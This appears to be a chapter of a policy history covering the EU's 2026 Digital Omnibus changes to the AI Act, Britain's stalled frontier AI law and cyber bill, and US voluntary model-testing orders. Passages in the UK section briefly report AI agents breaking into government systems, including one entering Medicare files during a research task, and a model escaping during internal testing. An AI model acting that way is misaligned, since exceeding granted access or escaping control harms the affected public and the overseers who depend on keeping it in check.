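Parliament and the Council had about eight months to act before the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council agreed its position on 13 March. Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reported that negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but disagreed over the products in Annex I. They reached one on 7 May after nine hours of talks.

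The European Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June, according to a footnote in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. Parliament's timeline for the AI Act wrongly dates the final adoption to 29 May.

Parliament's final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, so the compromise had less support than the negotiating position had in March.

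### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III systems, such as software for hiring, exams and loans, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and toys, by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The delay will have effects after those dates, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) clarifies that if a company has sold one unit before the duties begin, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling CV-sorting software in November 2027 could keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original date, only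 software launched before August 2026 would have qualified. Most companies update their software often, so how many systems stay exempt will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

#### Smaller companies

The original Act made some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff. The Omnibus extended several of them to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover. These companies can document their systems on a simpler form, and they face lower fines.

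For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower. If a company has a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine falls from €15 million to

0.03 × €100 million = €3 million.

Small mid-caps that break the Act's bans do not get the discount. Their maximum fine is still €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

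#### Products with their own safety laws

Manufacturers had complained that the Act duplicated existing product-safety laws. Under the Omnibus, most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices and lifts, the Commission may waive individual duties under the Act where the product's own law gives at least the same protection.

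The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure could endanger someone. For example, a program that reduces a lift's electricity use would normally not count, but one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would.

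#### The AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while national regulators supervise a bank's chatbot built on an OpenAI model. National regulators also remain responsible for AI in some sensitive areas, including policing, border control and the courts.

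The AI Office can inspect company premises in the EU, order a company to explain its system and impose fines. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The Omnibus requires the Office to have adequate resources for this but does not set a budget.

Central supervision saves companies from dealing with 27 countries' regulators, which is why it appeared in a simplification package. But it also makes enforcement against a large American developer more plausible, because a small member state would struggle to investigate OpenAI or Google alone.

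### What Parliament and the Council refused

The table compares the final law with the Commission's draft, as described in Niestadt's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Subject | Commission's draft, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirms that standards or other tools are ready, and no later than the dates in the final law | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
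| Staff knowledge of AI | No duty on companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Allowed in exceptional cases, with safeguards | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
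| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No new ban | Banned |

Registration matters because companies classify their own systems. A company can decide that its hiring software is not high-risk because it only does a narrow task, such as sorting files by date. If the company did not have to register that decision, regulators and campaigners might never learn the software existed. The EU's data protection authorities opposed dropping the requirement, and Parliament and the Council restored it. But companies no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons in the public database, so outsiders will find it harder to challenge their decisions.

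Since February 2025, the Act's "AI literacy" duty had required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. The final law requires only that companies take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. This is one of the few cases where the Omnibus weakened a duty already in force.

Restoring part of the literacy duty also reduced the Omnibus's potential savings. The Commission had estimated that its draft would save up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from removing the duty.

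Parliament and the Council were less strict about the start date. They replaced the Commission's conditional timetable with fixed dates, but chose the latest dates the draft allowed. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had asked for those dates. The Commission's version could have brought the rules in sooner, but that was unlikely because most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

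### The bans and transparency duties

The Omnibus kept all the bans that had applied since February 2025. It added bans on AI that makes realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. The Council and Parliament added them after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children around the start of 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* linked the ban on "nudification" to that scandal.

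A company breaks the new rules if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if it sells a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without major technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Those steps might include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. A business that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material. The Act does not cover personal use, so private individuals are outside the ban, but national criminal law can still apply to them.

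The bans add safety constraints to a law meant to reduce regulation. They also differ from policy in Washington, where the Justice Department in August supported xAI's lawsuit against a similar ban in Minnesota.

Most of the transparency duties, including those on chatbots and deepfakes, started on time on 2 August 2026. The EU delayed only one of these duties, marking AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, by four months and only for systems already on sale.

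### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The companies' call for a pause had the least effect on the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules took effect on schedule in August 2025, as did the Commission's power to fine developers in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act describes these duties only in general terms, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for the most capable ones.

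The safety chapter covers four main risks: loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer that signs must decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, test its models against those limits, and hold back or restrict a model that exceeds them. It must protect its models' weights from theft and send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time of release. It must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

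Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents.

By early August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

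The Code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, which is an official technical standard. Regulators presume that companies following a harmonised standard comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool, but following the Code does not give companies that presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

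Even so, the EU's rules for these models are stronger than the American state laws on frontier safety. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and it can fine a company that refuses. California and New York have no comparable power. The Commission appears not to have announced a fine against a model developer by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power, so nobody yet knows how firmly it will enforce the rules.

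### Why the EU delayed its rules

#### Missing standards

A technical standard turns a general duty into specific steps. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and a standard can set out how to measure and record it. Without a standard, each company has to work out what a regulator will accept.

The Omnibus attributes the new dates to late standards and the late appointment of national regulators. The record supports this. The standards bodies published their first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, so companies would have had no harmonised standards to follow if the high-risk rules had started in August.

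But the EU was partly responsible for the problem. The Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late, but the Commission had not done so. It also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Late standards explain only part of the Omnibus. Companies can train their staff or register a system without a technical standard, yet the Commission proposed to drop both duties.

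#### Competition with the United States and China

The wish to make Europe more competitive is a better explanation for those other cuts. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) described the Omnibus as part of an agenda to "boost Europe's competitiveness". *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) attributed the Commission's change of direction largely to a fear of missing out on AI.

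In Washington, Sacks wanted to protect a lead of a few months over China, while European leaders feared that they were already behind both the United States and China. The regulation mentions neither country. The Commission considered the changes technical, so it did not carry out a separate impact assessment and therefore did not estimate how much ground European companies would have lost under the original rules.

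Its savings estimates suggest that the effect on competition is small. The maximum of €429.5 million a year is less than €1 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. It would pay for three or four training runs at the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is spread across a very large number of businesses, few of which train such models. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, welcomed the proposal but warned that simplification alone would not reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

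The estimate covers only administrative costs, but a company might also drop a product because it cannot tell whether the product would be legal. That is a reasonable argument for clearer rules but a weaker one for postponing them, since companies will remain uncertain until the standards are available.

#### American trade pressure

In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules burdened American companies. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had urged the Commission not to adopt the Code of Practice. In an August joint trade statement, which did not mention the AI Act, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November the Financial Times quoted an EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act. Five days after the Commission proposed the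 Omnibus, Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

The Commission therefore had an incentive to please Washington. According to PYMNTS, the legal scholar Edoardo Celeste argued that EU digital laws had become bargaining chips, though his example was the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The law firm Lewis Silkin argued in *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) that talk of a "Washington effect" was overstated because the proposals were narrow and technical.

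The pattern of cuts also suggests that American pressure was a secondary cause. The Trump administration objected most directly to the Code of Practice, but the Commission published it and started the duties for general-purpose models on time. The EU then gave the AI Office more power over American companies and banned a practice associated with one of them. It did delay the rules on high-risk systems, but those rules apply to many European banks, employers and manufacturers, and European companies had asked for a delay themselves. American pressure may still have made it easier for the Commission to agree to the delay.

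### Deregulation or extra time

Critics of the Omnibus accused Europe of giving in to large technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the draft "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", Niestadt reported. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought it went far beyond targeted changes.

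Much of this criticism concerned the Commission's draft, and Parliament and the Council later softened or removed some of the provisions that critics disliked most. The objection to the missing impact assessment is harder to answer, because the change is more than technical. It postpones protection for job applicants and borrowers by 16 months and exempts systems launched in the meantime. European doctors also warned that changes to medical device laws could leave the Act's safeguards without effect for those devices, and the final law did not settle this. The Commission is not allowed to lower the overall level of protection when it waives overlapping duties, but it has until August 2027 to decide which ones to waive.

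Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the Omnibus from the opposite side. She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and she called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time. The law firm White & Case similarly told companies in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extension did not materially reduce the work they had to do.

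Parliament's two lead negotiators also described the result differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to a European Parliament press release. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the Omnibus preserved the Act's architecture.

Raposo and McNamara are more accurate about most of the high-risk duties, which companies will still have to meet. But Raposo understates the exemption for systems sold before the new dates and the cuts to the registration and AI literacy requirements. Both will remain after the delay ends.

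Whether the EU delays the rules again also depends on the standards bodies. In October 2026, 14 months before the Annex III rules were due to start, they had published one standard and were still developing the rest. If the remaining standards are not ready by late 2027, companies will be able to ask for another delay on the same grounds.

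## The United Kingdom's turn to growth and its unfinished AI law, 2025 to 2026

Unlike the EU, which had a statute to postpone, Britain had only Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Ministers put off the promised bill several times in 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 the AI minister saw no need for one. Frontier developers could still choose whether to let AISI, the government's testing institute, examine their models. In October 2026 ministers added a clause to a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect and test some AI suppliers, but the bill was not yet law at the end of November.

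### The growth plan of January 2025

On 13 January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley Park summit. Most dealt with computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford called for public computing capacity for AI to grow twentyfold by 2030 and for "AI growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster. He warned that Britain risked falling behind the United States and China, and wanted the country to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

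Clifford recommended more support for AISI and thought well-designed rules could encourage hospitals and businesses to adopt AI. But he also saw Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries, and he wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped AI-driven growth. Starmer backed the plan and said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. He set no date for regulation, and officials had more to understand as new models came out.

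In October 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, proposed "AI Growth Labs", where companies could test products under supervision while the government temporarily relaxed some rules. She suggested starting in fields such as health care, professional services and transport. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the rules she proposed relaxing mostly affected businesses that use AI. Britain had no binding rules on frontier developers for her to relax.

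### From AI safety to AI security

Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services.

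The timing made the new name look like a gesture towards Washington, where officials had begun to treat "AI safety" as a partisan phrase. AISI's work changed less than its name. It had studied the use of AI for weapons and hacking from the start, and it continued to study loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The main work it dropped was research on bias, which can lead an algorithm to turn people down unfairly for a job or a loan. Existing regulators still had to deal with those cases under general law.

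### The postponed bill

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised bill until at least the summer, partly because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which had set musicians and authors against the technology companies. This pushed the bill into the next session of Parliament. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025. The next session began in May 2026, but ministers still did not introduce a bill.

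Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his AI bill in March 2025. It would have created a national AI authority, but private members' bills rarely pass without government support. Ministers were more willing to legislate against particular abuses. In November 2025 they proposed letting approved testers check whether models could produce child abuse images, and in December they promised to ban nudification tools. Neither measure would require frontier developers to submit new models for general safety testing.

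The government meanwhile sought American investment. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two countries signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. They promised to promote AI policies that favoured innovation, and to have AISI work with its American counterpart, CAISI, on standards and on understanding advanced models. Around the same time, American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

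In December 2025 the Trump administration temporarily suspended the agreement because of trade disputes over matters including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain had passed no frontier AI law, but if ministers hoped that shelving the bill would protect the relationship with Washington, it was not enough to prevent the suspension.

### A new prime minister

By late August 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. On 18 September the Guardian reported that officials under Starmer had worked on compulsory testing of models before release, but that the work had since lapsed. The Starmer government had therefore come closer to keeping its promise than its public statements suggested.

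Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the promised bill, and divided its work. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, joined the Cabinet. The government published his main speech on AI, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), under the names of both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department. The cyber security minister sat in a third department, which covered digital policy and culture.

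At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

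John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train a model in Britain on material that it owns or has licensed. If it copies other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the copying is usually not a crime. The cost of licensing enough text may still keep developers away.

A larger gap in Narayan's argument is that copyright law can affect where a company trains a model, but driving training overseas does not make the model safer for British users. The models that worried the government came from abroad. Breese cited the case in which Getty Images claimed that Stability AI's image generator had copied its photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in Britain.

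### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The nearest thing to a frontier AI law came through a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a House of Lords committee began examining it in detail on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

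The bill updates regulations from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health care, to protect their computer systems. It extends those duties to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' IT. A company must report a serious attack within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The original bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. It also let regulators designate *critical suppliers*, meaning companies that sell directly to an essential service and whose failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. It placed no special duties on AI developers.

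#### The August powers over suppliers

On 24 August 2026 the government proposed letting ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to disable or remove its products. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, explained that ministers had adapted powers once used against the Chinese company Huawei in mobile networks, but with less transparency. Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the company that received an order, but they would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy.

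Ministers could presumably use this power against an AI company, because it covers services as well as equipment. It would let them keep a suspect model out of a power station's systems. But it would place no safety duty on the model's developer, which could keep selling it to everyone else.

#### From refusal to a government clause

Around the start of September, ministers rejected amendments to cover AI developers. Peers also wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government had not ruled out legislation, however. On 4 September it was exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

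News over the next few weeks added to the pressure. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, and reports emerged of AI agents from American laboratories attacking government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had got into files on a government Medicare site in June. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. He promised to look at the bill again.

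The government tabled its own AI clause on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their own models and penalise companies that refused. Smith, the journalist who opposed the clause, thought it could apply to developers anywhere in the world. A developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, possibly even if the customer had built its system on a model with downloadable weights.

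The government said the purpose was narrower: to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. How much these accounts differ in practice depends on later regulations, which ministers promised to consult industry about. Developers would therefore have no detailed duties when the bill became law.

The clause also differs from the frontier-model rules in California and Brussels, which depend largely on computing power. In Smith's example, the British clause covers a developer because an essential service uses its model. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model, and perhaps release it, before the government had any right to inspect it. The gap after release might be short, since banks, hospitals and energy companies adopt leading models quickly. But the clause would do little about a model that escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in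 July.

| Date | Step | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Bill introduced | No special duties |
| 24 August 2026 | Government proposes orders against risky suppliers | Could lose customers in critical sectors |
| Early September 2026 | Ministers reject amendments on AI developers | None |
| 19 October 2026 | Government tables AI clause | Could face inspection, testing and penalties |
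| 30 November 2026 | Burnham promises to pass the bill, with a further amendment | None until the bill becomes law |

Smith complained that the clause arrived at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. The complaint is fair, given how broad the power is. MPs had finished their own detailed work on the bill in June, when it contained no such power.

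The clause had not become law by 30 November. That day, Burnham said the government "will pass" the bill and would add a commitment to review whether the new rules should cover government services, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office.

### Money and a proposed global agreement

The government funded AI security more readily than it made time for an AI law. The Treasury announced an AI package on 24 October. The Budget allocated £500 million to frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. AISI would share this money with the other programmes.

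On 18 November a Commons committee published *Guardrails for Growth*. The title, like Clifford's plan, presents safety rules as compatible with the government's economic aims.

Then an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, made the subject urgent. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He also warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. At his request, AISI published a letter about the growing risks, warning that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

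Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hoped to reach during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would commit countries to four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of the technology for public benefit. The principle of independent checks would require much of what Labour had promised to make compulsory in Britain. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that "principles are not laws". In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank, backed British leadership through the G20 but warned that it needed support from the United States and China.

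### The fear of losing access

On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that Britain would not act alone because a law would be "counterproductive" if the country lost access to frontier models as a result. Companies developed these models first in the United States and later in China, he said, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he defended Britain's reliance on separate regulators for each sector and rejected compulsory outside testing before a model's public release. His position is compatible with the October clause, which concerns suppliers to essential services and does not require every new model to pass a test before release.

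Reynolds's argument resembles the one Sacks and Cruz made in Washington, but their concerns differed. Sacks and Cruz worried that rules would slow American developers enough for China to overtake them. Britain has no comparable lead, and Reynolds worried instead that foreign developers would respond to a British rule by not selling their models in Britain, leaving British companies and public services with worse technology than their competitors.

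The two arguments therefore need different evidence. The American one needs evidence that a rule would take up much of a lead measured in months, and the British one needs evidence that a developer would sooner give up British customers than comply. A developer could leave because it objected to handing over secrets, even if complying would take almost no time, and it might stay under a slow and expensive rule if the market was valuable enough.

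Losing access to the newest models would do real damage, so the access argument is more serious than a general appeal to growth. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October Narayan described how a central monitoring service had cut the time the government took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and how officials had used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software. If a safety law left British defenders without the newest models while attackers had them, it could make the country less secure.

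However, there is little evidence that a testing law would have this effect. In its study of delayed releases, GovAI mostly attributed the delays to data protection law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell models in the EU despite their duties under the AI Act. If Britain accepted the documents they already prepare for the EU, a British testing law would add little work. But Britain has less bargaining power, since its population of about 69 million is less than a sixth of the EU's, so a developer might refuse a British demand that it would accept from the EU.

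American policy has also been a clearer cause of lost access to AI models than British law. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw models, and the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. Both happened while Britain had no frontier AI statute. Light regulation may avoid giving companies a reason to leave, but it cannot secure access that another government controls.

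Reynolds also said that no single country could pass a law to deal with the problem. That is a better argument for coordination than for doing nothing. If the United States required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by leaving Britain, and the access problem would mostly disappear. Agreement with China would matter less for this purpose, though it would matter a lot to anyone worried about the United States losing its lead. Until the United States agrees, however, this reasoning gives its government a large say in British safety law.

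### Whether AISI's testing needs legal force

By October 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, an unusually large team for such a government body. Developers had often given it access to models before release, because it could find weaknesses their own staff had missed and its approval of their methods carried some weight with customers and governments. In December 2025 AISI reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. It still broke the safeguards of every system it tested. The improvement cannot all be due to AISI, but the finding suggests that developers can strengthen safeguards without a British law, and that outside testers can measure the change.

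A voluntary system also lets testers and developers adapt quickly. A statute would have to define a frontier model and a sufficient test, and both change every year. Under a statute, developers who had shared unfinished work with officials in confidence might give them only what the law required. AISI can test models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3, without the developer's cooperation.

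The system's weakness became clear in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, described the institute's earlier access as a form of patronage that depended on American companies and, officials now suspected, on the US government. Narayan announced in October that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Britain still had no legal means of preventing a company from withholding access again.

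AISI also cannot make a developer act on what it finds. Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*), but this was a request that a company under pressure from its rivals could ignore. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also wanted more testing of models (Ingham, 2026, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*).

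But a legal duty to give AISI access would not have solved the problem in September if Washington had caused it. If American officials barred a company from showing a model to foreign testers, and British law barred it from selling an untested one, the company would have to withhold the model from Britain. Britain would then lose the product as well as the test, as Reynolds feared. The duty would work much better against a company that was free to cooperate but preferred not to.

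Britain could avoid most of this conflict by first requiring developers to hand over their test results and report serious incidents. Large developers already report on their models' risks in California and the EU, so they would have little reason to stop serving British customers over a duty to send AISI the same information. Incident reports have limits, because a company can only report what it notices. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that the intrusion into the Australian Medicare site took months to detect and disclose.

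## The return of federal model testing and new bills in the United States, 2026

While British ministers put off a law on frontier models, the Trump administration began asking American developers to let it examine their models voluntarily before release, without bringing back the compulsory reports that Trump had ended in January 2025. Soon afterwards, the administration was influencing who could use some of the newest models. By December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would make outside checks compulsory and let the government block dangerous models.

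### Mythos and CAISI's testing agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. It gave access only to selected partners, through a cyber security programme called Project Glasswing. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dated a "remarkable shift" in the AI policy debate from this announcement. For months beforehand, Trump's officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and dealt with AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

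These officials accepted hacking as a danger more readily than bias or loss of control. Lutnick had already put cybersecurity on CAISI's list of "demonstrable risks" in 2025, and the government's own systems were at risk. A model that finds software flaws quickly also helps whoever uses it first, so officials had a practical reason to want access before foreign hackers, whatever they thought of safety rules in general.

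CAISI already tested models, but its leadership was unstable. In April the AI researcher Collin Burns lost the job of running it after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer.

In May, under its new director Chris Fall, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Trump's priorities. That spring, according to NIST, CAISI agreed to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency. All of these arrangements depended on the other party's consent.

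### The signing abandoned on 21 May

Officials had meanwhile drafted an executive order asking developers for early access to models like Mythos. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Few other safety measures of the period were stalled so directly by concerns about competition with China.

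Trump signed a revised version of the order on 2 June, after a 12-day delay. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult, which gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a formal part in the work.

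Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* noted that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". But both the May draft and the signed order ruled out mandatory licensing, so the companies' remaining complaint was about the length of a voluntary review.

### What the June order asks for

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) begins by crediting America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then says that advanced AI brings new national security considerations. It mentions adversaries who might steal American technology but does not name China. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents stronger cyber security and continued leadership in AI as parts of the same policy.

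Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. They had to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others.

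A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The developer decides how long to wait before releasing the model to the public. The order sets no safety standard and does not require the developer to fix anything that officials find.

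Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the review scheme, but they keep the powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

The rest of the order is mostly about defence. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

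| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Who applies the threshold | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
| Company's participation | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
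| Main dangers | Biological and other weapons, hacking, escape from human control | Hacking |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

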